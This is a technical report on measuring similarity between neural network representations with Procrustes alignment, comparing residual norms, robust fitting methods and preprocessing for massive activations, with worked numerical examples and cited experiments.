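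Conic relaxation can show how far a solution is from the optimum. Fulová and Trnovská express the orthogonality of Q using a larger matrix, with Q and Qᵀ in two corners and identity matrices in the other two. This matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and its rank must equal the number of units. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem that a standard solver can solve globally. Its optimum is a lower bound on the original problem's optimum, and they then search for an orthogonal solution with a value close to that bound.

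They tested the spectral norm on 100 small problems, each with an unknown 10 × 4 matrix. The lower bound averaged 1.702 and the solutions averaged 1.749, so the solutions were typically within about 3% of the best possible value. Finding them took 33 or 76 seconds on average, depending on the search method, which makes the approach impractical for a layer with hundreds of units. (The paper's ℓ1 norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, so its results for that norm do not apply to the row-sum norm.)

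The lower bound would probably be looser for networks that match poorly. Without the rank condition, Q can shrink Y as well as rotate it, and shrinking reduces the error wherever the two networks don't match.

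## Which norm recovers the right alignment when tested?

In tests with a known rotation, the row-sum norm does best when a few points are wrong and worst when all of them are. These tests used artificial points, random graphs and word vectors. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the norms on neural network activations.

Jasa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the Frobenius, spectral and row-sum norms. Their networks are random graphs (vertices joined by random links), not neural networks. The paper stores each point as a column, while X and Y here have one row per input, so its sum of column lengths is the row-sum norm in this report's notation.

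### Ten points in a plane

The first tests use ten points in a plane, each between 0.5 and 0.65 from the origin. Jasa and colleagues rotated all ten by 112.5 degrees and then displaced some of them. For each norm, they looked for the rotation that best brought the points back. They allowed only rotations and did not centre the points.

The table shows how far each fitted angle was from the correct one, in radians, with degrees in brackets. The figures come from *A 2D illustration of Spectral and Robust Procrustes* (Bergmann, 2025), in which one of the paper's authors reran the tests.

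| Displacement | Frobenius | Spectral | Row-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, by 2 each, at right angles | 0.010 (0.6°) | 0 | 0 |
| Two points, by 1 and 2, at right angles | 0.123 (7°) | 0.248 (14°) | 0 |
| Two points, by 2.2 and 2, in similar directions | 0.397 (23°) | 0.786 (45°) | 0 |
| All ten points, along one line | 0 | 0 | 0.595 (34°) |
| All ten points, half as far along that line, plus random noise | 0.052 (3°) | 0.011 (0.6°) | 0.563 (32°) |

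For the third test, the paper's table lists 0.79 for the Frobenius norm and 0.40 for the spectral norm. These two entries are probably swapped, because the paper's text describes the spectral fit as getting worse faster, and a hand calculation from the ten points gives 0.397 for the Frobenius fit.

That calculation also explains why the Frobenius error varies so much. If θᵢ is the extra turn that point i would need beyond the correct rotation, the fit is wrong by an angle θ with

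tan θ = Σ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖ sin θᵢ / Σ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

Only the two displaced points contribute to the numerator. In the first test they contribute 0.80 and −0.83, which nearly cancel. In the third they contribute −0.29 and −0.83, which add up to −1.12, and the denominator is 2.67. The error in the first test was therefore tiny only because of where the two points happened to be moved.

The spectral norm's success in the first test was also luck. The two displacements were perpendicular and equal in length, so the residual had two equal singular values, both 2. Any small rotation lowers one and raises the other, so the spectral norm, which is the larger of the two, rises in either direction. When the displacements differ in length or are not perpendicular, the singular values are no longer equal, and the spectral error was then about twice the Frobenius error.

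### Why the row-sum fit did not move

Minimizing the row-sum norm would have recovered the correct rotation in the first three tests, however far the two points had moved. Let ℓ be a point's distance from the origin before any displacement. Turning the fit away from the correct rotation by an angle φ puts a point that matched perfectly 2ℓ sin(φ/2) from its target, and brings a displaced point closer to its target by at most 2ℓ sin(φ/2). The values of ℓ add up to about 4.6 for the eight unmoved points and 1.0 for the two displaced ones, so every such turn increases the total distance between points and their targets.

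This protection requires the displaced points to be far from the origin in only one of the two sets. An input's pull on the row-sum fit is at most the length of its shorter activation vector. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the odd input had long activation vectors in both networks, so its pull grew with their length.

For language models, the row-sum norm should therefore work well if only one network has massive activations and the other inputs match closely. If both networks have them at the first token, that token can still strongly affect the fit.

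### When every point moves

In the last two tests, every point has moved, so none matches exactly under the correct rotation, and the row-sum fit misses by more than 30 degrees. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a 512-unit layer, where the row-sum norm gave less protection once the ordinary inputs also had errors. Separately trained networks resemble the last two tests more than the first three, because nearly every input has some mismatch.

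The fourth test, however, was bound to suit the Frobenius norm. Jasa and colleagues moved each point along the same line by a different amount, and chose the amounts to be perpendicular to both coordinates of the original points, so that the products of the amounts with either coordinate sum to zero. The displacement therefore drops out of the matrix YᵀX, and the Frobenius fit recovers the correct angle exactly, however large the displacement. The spectral fit does too, because in this case turning away from the correct angle can only add to the residual.

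The fifth test is the only one in which the spectral norm clearly beat both others, but it is weak evidence. It used a single random draw of noise, with all values between 0 and 0.5, which also shifted the whole set of points by about 0.25 in each coordinate. Since the points were not centred, that shift alone would turn the Frobenius fit by about 0.07 radians on average. The random part of the noise would typically turn it by a further 0.09 radians in either direction. With that much variation, a difference between 0.052 and 0.011 in one draw does not show that the spectral norm is better.

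In this test, the plug-in solution, the Frobenius rotation, came very close to minimizing the spectral norm of the residual. It exceeded the minimum of about 3.14 by only 0.0003, although it differed by 0.04 radians from the rotation that attains that minimum.

### Detecting a change between two graphs

The paper's larger experiments test whether two graphs came from the same random process. In a random dot product graph, each vertex has a hidden position, and the probability of a link between two vertices is the dot product of their positions. Rotating all the positions together doesn't change any of these probabilities, so we must align the positions estimated from two graphs before comparing them, as we do with activations.

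Jasa and colleagues used graphs of 1,000 vertices with three-dimensional positions. They tested each norm in three steps:

1. Generate 1,000 pairs of graphs from the same hidden positions. For each pair, estimate the positions, align them and calculate the norm of the residual.
2. Set a threshold that only 5% of these unchanged pairs exceed.
3. Generate 1,000 pairs in which the second graph has altered positions, and count how many exceed the threshold.

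The fraction from the last step is the test's power. The team repeated the procedure for changes of various sizes and averaged the results over 100 randomly generated models.

The tests used three kinds of change. A diffuse change adds a little random noise to every position. A rank-one change moves all the vertices along one line by different amounts. These amounts can follow a pattern already present in the positions, be perpendicular to all such patterns, or lie halfway between. A scattered change replaces the positions of only some vertices.

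| Change | Most power | Second | Least power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Frobenius | Row-sum | Spectral |
| Rank-one, following existing patterns | Row-sum | Frobenius, close behind | Spectral |
| Rank-one, halfway | Row-sum | Frobenius | Spectral |
| Rank-one, perpendicular | Frobenius | Row-sum | Spectral |
| Scattered | Row-sum | Frobenius | Spectral, far behind |

The spectral norm did about as well as the other norms on weak rank-one changes and fell behind as the changes grew, although Jasa and colleagues had suggested it might be more sensitive to such changes. The test used only three dimensions, however, which left little room for an advantage because the spectral norm could exclude the noise in only two of them. In a layer with 512 units it could exclude the noise in 511, so the result could be different.

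The row-sum norm's success at detecting scattered changes, where it did best, is harder to explain, since the Frobenius norm squares errors and should make a few large ones stand out more. The sparsity of the graphs may be the reason. The printed settings imply only about seven links per vertex, so some estimated positions are probably far off even in unchanged pairs. Squaring those errors would make the Frobenius norm vary more by chance and raise its threshold.

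### How little the plug-in solution lost

Jasa and colleagues also calculated the power for the spectral and row-sum norms at the Frobenius rotation. For diffuse changes, the curves were almost indistinguishable from those at each norm's own optimum. The gaps were also minimal for scattered changes. The largest gap, for the row-sum norm with perpendicular rank-one changes, was still fairly small.

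This result is useful for anyone who wants a test that is easy to compute, but it is weak evidence on whether the Frobenius rotation is right. Each version of the test had its own threshold, calculated the same way as its test value. If the plug-in value is 5% too high for both changed and unchanged pairs, the threshold is also 5% too high and the power stays the same. The plug-in version can reportedly even have more power than the exact one.

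Finding the exact optimum also added little computing time in these experiments. The time for one power curve, which required 42,000 graphs, rose from about 1,045 to 1,200 seconds. But a rotation in three dimensions has only three free parameters, and Jasa and colleagues leave open how well the solvers would scale to many dimensions.

### Detecting a change and resisting it

How well a norm detects differences doesn't tell us how well it resists outliers when fitting a rotation, because a detection test should react strongly when a few points change, while an outlier-resistant fit should keep the same rotation. The maximum-row norm, for example, would react strongly to one badly mismatched input, but it would also let that input determine the rotation.

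The row-sum norm did well at both tasks when only a few points changed, but for different reasons. In the planar tests, it found the correct rotation. In the graph tests, it did nearly as well when computed at the Frobenius rotation, so its advantage came from how it adds up the errors rather than from a better fit. The graph tests therefore support using the row-sum norm to measure what remains after an ordinary Procrustes fit, but they do not show that we should use it for the fit itself.

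The scattered changes were also mild compared with the outliers in language models. With the settings printed in the paper, a replaced position is typically a little over twice as long as an unchanged one, while the first-token vector estimated earlier for LLaMA2-7B was about 150 times as long as an ordinary one.

Baran and Bergmann's later solver tests reach 15 dimensions, but they do not fill this gap. They changed four entries by 0.1 in matrices with entries from 0 to 1, and compared the final row-sum norms and running times without reporting how close the rotations were to the true one. In three dimensions, with only six points, both solvers found a rotation with a lower row-sum norm than the true rotation. With so few unchanged points, even the exact row-sum optimum can be the wrong rotation.

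### A different norm for word vectors

The closest tests on learned representations use word vectors from different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Refinement by ℓ1 Norm Optimisation*, Peng, Lin and Stevenson (2021) refined alignments produced by other methods. For each pair of languages, they collected pairs of words that were each other's nearest match, then adjusted the rotation to minimise the ℓ1 norm of the residual (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). As a control, they refitted the rotation to the same word pairs with the Frobenius norm.

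The table shows the percentage of English test words that each method translated correctly. The starting alignments come from MUSE, which learns to match two languages without a dictionary.

| English to | Starting alignment | Frobenius refit | ℓ1 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Spanish | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| French | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| Russian | 44.0 | 43.8 | 45.6 |
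| Chinese | 32.5 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

The gains from the ℓ1 norm were small but consistent, and usually larger for distantly related languages and for vectors trained on less similar texts. Another test used a classifier trained in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then applied it to other languages using the aligned vectors. With MUSE alignments, its accuracy in German was 63.5% after the ℓ1 refit and 61.1% after the Frobenius refit.

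Peng and colleagues also found that the Frobenius refit mainly reduced the largest distances between paired words, while the ℓ1 refit reduced the distances for most pairs. This supports their explanation that a few bad pairs had skewed the Frobenius fit.

The ℓ1 norm differs from the row-sum norm, though. It changes when we rotate the coordinates, as a sum over units does, so the best ℓ1 rotation depends on the axes of the target vectors.

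The computation was also slow, taking three hours on average and up to twelve, while an ordinary Procrustes fit took less than a second. To reduce the running time, the team limited how far the solver could move from its starting point, so it may not have found the true ℓ1 optimum. They did not test the much faster reweighting method for the row-sum norm.

### Removing the bad pairs instead

For English–Russian, Peng and colleagues also tried keeping the Frobenius norm and removing outliers, using a standard quartile rule to drop word pairs with unusually large distances. Many of these pairs involved words with several meanings, such as "state", whose Russian partner means only "status". Refitting without them gave 45.9% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the original Frobenius refit and 45.6% for the ℓ1 refit.

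Removing outliers worked as well as changing the norm, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the team found the outliers with a reference dictionary of correct translations, which the ℓ1 refit did not use.

In *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019) removed bad pairs without a reference dictionary. They first confirmed that such pairs do harm, using ten points in a plane, where one mismatched pair moved the Frobenius fit away from the correct position for the other nine. They then applied a known rotation to 300-dimensional English word vectors and estimated it from 5,000 pairs, some deliberately wrong. The error on 1,500 other words rose with the proportion of wrong pairs. Wrong pairs degraded an unrestricted linear map more than the rotation.

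The method assumes that each pair is either a match with a small random error or pure noise. It starts with an ordinary Procrustes fit to all pairs, labels each pair as match or noise, whichever is more likely, and refits the rotation to the matches alone. It repeats the labeling and refitting until the share of matches stabilizes. In the test with a known rotation, this removed the error completely.

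The gains were much smaller on real translation, where average accuracy over ten runs rose by 0.1 points for Italian, 0.5 for Spanish, 0.7 for German and 1.1 for Finnish. The method rejected English–Italian pairs such as "dog" with "dog" and "good" with "santo". Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues point out that the test dictionaries contain similar errors, which would hide some of the improvement.

The same method rejected 45.5% of the words when the team aligned English vectors from the 1900s with vectors from the 1990s. Some of those words had changed meaning, and the new fit matched "car" with "car", whereas the ordinary fit had matched it with "cab". But because the method rejected nearly half of the words, a good fit on the rest describes only part of the relation between the two sets.

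### Finding matches before fitting anything

Both removal methods begin with a rotation that bad pairs may already have distorted. Wu, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Inlier Recovery for Robust Registration via Gram-Matrix Overlap*, avoid this by comparing dot products, which rotation does not change. They centre the data and scale every vector to length 1. Then, for every two inputs, they calculate the dot product in each set and multiply the two results. If both inputs match across the sets, the two dot products are the same, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. If either input does not match, the product averages zero.

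Each input's score is the sum of its products with the other inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 512 units, and half of the inputs match. Two random vectors of length 1 have a squared dot product of 1/512 on average, so a matching input scores about 5,000/512, or 9.8. An input that does not match scores about zero, give or take 100/512, or 0.2, so the two groups are easy to separate.

The method can work even when only a small minority of inputs match. If k inputs match, each has a score of about k/512, while the noise is still about 100/512. So k needs to be only a few times 100, the square root of the number of inputs. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind, up to logarithmic factors, when the numbers of inputs and dimensions grow together.

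The proof assumes that the vectors spread evenly in all directions and that the vectors for matching inputs differ only by a rotation. Activations often violate both assumptions. If two networks share only one dominant direction, that direction can make their dot products similar for nearly every pair of inputs, so all the inputs would seem to match. The experiments tested the method on brain scans and images, but not on activations.

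### Neural activations

The word-vector results only partly apply to neural networks. A dictionary can contain wrong translations, but running the same input through two networks always gives rows that correspond. An outlier is then either a real difference between the networks or an input with an enormous activation vector in both. Word-alignment methods often scale each vector to length 1 first, so their remaining outliers are mismatched pairs, not very long vectors. The gains of about a point show that a robust fit can help with ordinary errors, but they don't show how it would handle massive activations.

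The closest test on activations is the experiment by Soares and colleagues that moved 2% of a vision transformer's activation vectors. It compared different similarity scores but included neither Procrustes nor alternative norms. Two scores based on canonical correlation analysis fell less than CKA as the displacement grew, but still noticeably. The experiment compared one network's activations with an altered copy, so all the unmoved points matched perfectly. The row-sum norm had its greatest advantage in the planar tests under that same condition.

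## How should a comparison be run and reported when a few units dominate?

Changing the norm protects a comparison less than choosing the inputs carefully and checking where the variance lies before fitting the alignment. A hypothetical pair of language models shows the effect of each precaution.

Each model has a layer of 100 units. We run 100 texts of 100 tokens through both, which gives 10,000 inputs. In each model the activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions.

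| Directions | Variance of each | Correlation between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 first-token direction | 99 | 1 |
| 1 large direction | 60 | 0 |
| 18 ordinary directions | 2 | 0.8 |
| 80 weak directions | 0.05 | 0 |

The first-token direction has the value 100 at the start of each text and 0 elsewhere. The large direction has the value 7.75 for half of the inputs and −7.75 for the rest, but the two models divide the inputs in unrelated ways. The total variance in each model is 199. The first-token direction contributes 99 to the match and the ordinary directions contribute 18 × 2 × 0.8 = 28.8, so the Procrustes similarity is 127.8/199, or 0.64. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below ignore sampling noise.

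### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs and token positions. Each row must represent the same piece of text in both models, so if the tokenizers differ, compare whole words or sentences. Note whether each tokenizer adds a start marker, because this affects which token gets the massive activation.
2. Split the texts into a fitting set and a test set. Keep all tokens from one text together, since they are too closely related to count as independent data.
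3. Plot the length of every row and the share of variance in each principal component, for both models. Do this before fitting, so that the resulting score cannot influence the choice of remedy.
4. Apply a remedy if the plots call for one, then subtract the column means. Centring comes after dropping rows because extreme rows shift the means.
5. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, and keep both norms for the report.
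6. Compute YᵀX on the fitting set and take Q = UVᵀ from its SVD.
7. Process the test set with the means and principal components from the fitting set, then compute tr(XᵀYQ)/(‖X‖‖Y‖). Taking the nuclear norm of the test set's own YᵀX would fit a new rotation and defeat the purpose of the split.

In the invented models, the plots in step 3 show 100 rows of length about 100 and 9,900 of length about 10. They also show two large components, which account for 50% and 30% of the variance. The long rows explain the first component but not the second.

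Real models differ in the same way. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position cut the largest component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone who excludes first tokens should therefore plot the row lengths and variances again afterwards.

### What each remedy does to the score

The table shows each remedy applied to the invented models, with and without first tokens. We assume for now that every direction is a single unit in both models.

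| Remedy | First tokens included | First tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Clip the five highest-variance units | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Scale every input to length 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Standardise every unit | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Remove the largest direction | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Remove the two largest directions | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partial whitening | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Full whitening | 0.15 | 0.15 |

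The same two models can produce scores from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the preprocessing, so a score means little unless the preprocessing is reported with it. The 0.72 score covers the ordinary and weak directions, while the 0.29 score also includes the large direction, on which the models disagree. The better choice between these two scores depends on whether the large direction matters for the question.

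Excluding first tokens is the simplest remedy and keeps the score independent of rotation, but the comparison then no longer covers those tokens. Full stops and line breaks can also have massive activations, so excluding tokens by position alone may miss some extreme rows.

Scaling each input's row to length 1 limits the influence of any one row and also preserves rotation invariance. However, it discards differences in length, which may carry information, and it doesn't reduce the share of a large direction that every input uses. In the invented models, that direction accounts for about 60% of an ordinary row's squared length both before and after scaling.

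*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) used clipping to measure how many directions a model uses, not to compare models. It limited the five highest-variance units to within three standard deviations of their means. Those units held 19% of the variance on average, ranging from 4% to 31% across models. Clipping keeps every row and unit, but it works on individual units, so its effect can change when the models are rotated. If we rotate both invented models so that each direction is spread evenly over all 100 units, no five units stand out, and clipping any five gives a similarity of about 0.63 instead of 0.35.

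Standardising every unit (dividing it by its standard deviation) makes the score depend even more on the axes. The score is 0.15 when each direction is a single unit, 0.21 when one model's directions are spread evenly over its units, and 0.64 when both models' directions are. The relation between the models is the same in all three cases, and ordinary Procrustes gives 0.64 every time.

Removing the k largest principal components works in any coordinates, but those components may contain something important, or k may be right for one model and wrong for the other. If only one model has a large direction, removing one component from each deletes an ordinary direction from the other model. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on activations without the largest component, then added it back to the output so that it wasn't lost. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important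 features that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

### Why whitening gives noise a full vote

Partial whitening shrinks the differences in variance between directions without removing them. The version in the table divides each direction by the square root of its standard deviation, so a variance of 99 becomes about 10 and a variance of 0.05 becomes about 0.22. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists a distance with an adjustable amount of whitening. That amount determines which transformations the distance ignores, so it belongs in the report.

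Full whitening replaces X with X(XᵀX)^(−½), and Y likewise. The columns of each whitened matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so with n units the Frobenius norm is √n. The Procrustes fit then uses the singular values of

M = (YᵀY)^(−½) YᵀX (XᵀX)^(−½)

For vectors a and b of length 1, aᵀMb is the correlation between one weighted sum of Y's units and one weighted sum of X's. The largest singular value of M is the highest correlation that any such pair can reach. The next is the highest among pairs that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … of canonical correlation analysis. Dividing their sum by the product of the two norms gives

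**s = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ) / n**

After full whitening, the Procrustes similarity is the average canonical correlation, so each direction counts as 1/n of the score, whatever its original variance. In the invented models, the canonical correlations sum to 1 + 18 × 0.8 = 15.4, which gives a score of 15.4/100 ≈ 0.15. The 80 weak directions hold 2% of the variance but make up 80% of the directions averaged. Whitening prevents a large direction from dominating, but the score can then depend mostly on how many directions contain noise.

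### Too few inputs make networks look alike

Whitened or not, a fitted rotation can match accidents in the sample. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, by Pospisil and colleagues, works out how large the effect is for two unrelated networks whose n units are independent and equally variable. With m inputs, each entry of YᵀX divided by m is an average of m random products, so its typical size is 1/√m instead of zero. When n is large and m is much larger still, the singular values of this matrix follow a known curve, the quarter-circle law, with an average of (8/3π)√(n/m). The similarity is therefore about

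s ≈ 0.85 √(n/m)

even though the true similarity is zero. To bring this chance level down to 0.1, we need about 72 inputs per unit, or about 295,000 tokens for a layer of 4,096 units. Halving it again takes four times as many.

With 100 inputs per unit, as in the invented models, the fully whitened score on the fitting set would be about 0.22 instead of 0.15, because the unrelated directions match by chance. With the two largest directions removed and no whitening, chance matches add only about 0.01, because the weak directions have so little variance.

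The same paper tested the effect on 100 units from each of two ResNet-50 image networks, treating the similarity over 432,064 images as the true value. With small samples, the usual estimate was up to three times too high, and the error shrank slowly as the sample grew. The error also tended to be larger for sets of units whose variance lay in fewer directions (a correlation of −0.31). If one network has a dominant direction and another doesn't, their scores could therefore differ in bias as well as in similarity.

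Apart from small errors in the norms, the expected scores on the fitting set and a test set lie on either side of the true similarity. Q is the best rotation for the fitting set, so on average it does at least as well there as the best rotation for all possible inputs. On new inputs, it can't beat that rotation on average. A wide gap between the two scores means that more inputs are needed.

Pospisil and colleagues also offer an estimator with less bias but more variance. It correctly gave about zero for unrelated groups of mouse neurons, where the usual estimate was too high. But for groups of 40 neurons responding to 400 images, its confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, they narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

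### Baselines

Shuffling the rows of Y breaks the link between the networks and leaves everything else intact, so the shuffled score estimates the chance level for the actual data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a correction for any similarity score. They repeat the shuffle at least 200 times, take a threshold τ that about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and report

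(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. If a study reports the best score over many pairs of layers, the same shuffle must apply to every layer, and the threshold must come from the best shuffled score. Otherwise deeper networks look more similar just because there are more pairs to choose from.

The correction can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 image–text pairs. The correlation between Procrustes similarity and the language model's ability was 0.89 before correction and 0.39 after. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation only fell from 0.85 to 0.84.

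However, an ordinary shuffle does not correct for a shared outlier. In the invented models, it moves most first tokens to other positions, so the shuffled score is close to zero and 0.64 looks high by comparison. A better baseline shuffles first tokens only among themselves and other tokens only among themselves. The first-token direction still matches perfectly, and the baseline is 99/199, or about 0.50. Putting τ = 0.50 into the correction gives 0.29, the same score we got by excluding first tokens. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require restricted shuffles of this general kind.

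Untrained copies of both networks, run on the same inputs, provide a different baseline. Similar inputs can stay similar after passing through random weights, so untrained networks may score well above the shuffled level. Only the excess over the untrained score is evidence of what the networks learned. Both comparisons must use the same number of inputs, because very small samples can make untrained networks look almost identical.

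Repeating the whole procedure on a second sample of texts shows how much the score varies with the choice of texts. Resampling individual tokens would understate this variation, for the same reason that the split in step 2 must be by text.

### What to report beside the score

Along with the score, a report should first give the share of it that comes from each singular value of YᵀX. In the invented models, one direction supplies 99 of 127.8, or 77%, and each ordinary direction supplies just over 1%. These shares let a reader see that the 0.64 mostly reflects a single pattern.

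The second is the score after removing the k largest directions from each model, for several values of k.

| Directions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0 |

The score swings widely at first and then stays near 0.7 until no ordinary directions are left, so the plateau is a better summary than any single entry. Reporting only k = 1 would have suggested that the models have little in common. The table assumes that the ordinary directions are ranked in the same order in both models. If the orders differ, removing components deletes different content from each model, and the score falls faster.

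Two studies show how much the leading components can affect CKA. In *Geometric Stability*, removing only the largest component from a representation reduced its linear CKA with the original to 0.27. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neighbouring layers of LLaMA2 chat models and found that CKA closely followed the agreement of the top three components. Agreement over the top ten did not show the same pattern.

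A report should break the residual down by direction and by input. In the invented models, the average squared length of the residual is 142.4 per input, and the large direction accounts for 120 of that, or 84%. The first-token direction contributes nothing. The breakdown by input shows a split that the average hides: about half of the residuals have a length near 4.7 and half near 16.2, depending on whether the two models agree on the large direction.

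Reporting the spectral and row-sum norms at the same rotation takes almost no extra work. To put all three norms on a common scale, we divide the Frobenius and spectral norms by the square root of the number of inputs, and the row-sum norm by the number of inputs.

| Norm of the residual, per input | All directions | Two largest removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| Spectral | 11.0 | 0.9 |
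| Row-sum | 10.5 | 4.7 |

With all directions included, the spectral norm is nearly as large as the Frobenius norm, so almost all of the mismatch lies in one direction. After the removal, it is about a fifth of the Frobenius norm because many directions share the error. If the row-sum value were far below the Frobenius value, a few inputs would account for much of the mismatch, and it would be worth trying the reweighted row-sum fit to see whether Q changes.

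### When units should be matched instead

Aligning networks by rotation is the wrong method if the claim is about individual units, for example that two networks both have a neuron for curved edges. It is also doubtful just after a ReLU, which fixes the axes. In those cases we should look for matching units instead.

If the networks have equal widths, we can search for the reordering of Y's units that brings them closest to X's. *Soft Matching Distance* extends this to unequal widths by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. Each unit of X has a weight of 1/n_X to distribute and each unit of Y must receive 1/n_Y, where n_X and n_Y are the widths. The method finds the distribution P that minimises

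Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

where xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of the activation matrices. With equal widths, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one matching.

The fixed weights prevent a wide network from looking similar to everything. Suppose X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. If every unit in X or Y is matched to its most similar unit in Z, both networks match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a similarity of 0.5 to Z, because each lacks counterparts for half of Z's units.

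Like Kapoor and colleagues, Khosla and Williams found that rotating one image network away from its own axes made its units match the other network's units less well. This held even when the two networks had different architectures or training data.

An outlier unit can also dominate the squared distances in soft matching. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) scores soft matching by the average correlation between matched units, which gives every unit equal weight. Standardising units is harmless here because the axes are already fixed. Extreme rows are still a problem because any two units with huge values at first tokens will correlate strongly, whatever they do elsewhere.

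### What the ReSi benchmark found

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of their six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or predictions. The others check whether it distinguishes networks trained in different ways, such as on true or random labels, and whether it rates nearby layers as more similar than distant ones.

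No measure ranked first in every domain of the benchmark. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. These results support choosing a measure to suit the question, and only weakly support using any one measure by default.

The benchmark's most relevant result is that scaling the matrices to norm 1 helped Procrustes in one test and hurt it in another. Both versions centred the matrices. In separating BERT networks by how random their training labels were, Procrustes scored 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without, where 1 is perfect. On one graph network, its correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without. Overall size can be informative or distracting, so it makes sense to report both matrices' norms as well as the scaled score.

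CKA did well on language in ReSi despite its extreme sensitivity to large directions. This may be because ReSi used only last-layer representations. In the Llama and Qwen models described earlier, a late block cancels the massive activations before that point, so the rankings may not hold for middle layers.

### Checking the match by stitching

One can test whether a match is usable by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, as Csiszárik and colleagues did. If the stitched network is nearly as accurate as the second network alone, the mapped activations contain what the later layers need.

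The map between two networks must be fitted to their activations rather than trained for accuracy on the task. In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 image networks and connected their layers with linear maps plus a constant. When they trained the map for accuracy, they could feed the output of the last of eight blocks back in after the first block and lose almost no accuracy. A separate detector could easily tell the mapped activations from real ones, so the map had found unnatural inputs that happened to produce the right labels. When they compared layers within a single network, a layer came out as most similar to itself only 64% of the time with maps trained for accuracy, but every time with maps fitted directly to the activations.

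They also asked which measures could pair up corresponding layers of two separately trained ResNets, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96% |
| Direct fit, judged by its error | 93% |
| Direct fit, judged by stitched accuracy | 66% |
| Map trained for accuracy | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 19% |

The Procrustes formula in Balogh and Jelasity's paper does not scale the matrices to norm 1, so a layer with small activations can come out closest to every layer it is compared with. They do not report a scaled version, so the poor Procrustes result in their table is weak evidence about the similarity s.

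To stitch with a Procrustes rotation, we subtract Y's means, apply Q, and then undo the preprocessing by restoring X's overall scale and adding X's means. If the fit excluded first tokens, the second network should keep its own activations at those positions, since deleting massive activations can by itself wreck a language model. If the fit removed large directions, we can replace them with their average values in the second network. A random rotation with the same preprocessing is a good control because it shows how much accuracy comes from the parts the second network kept.
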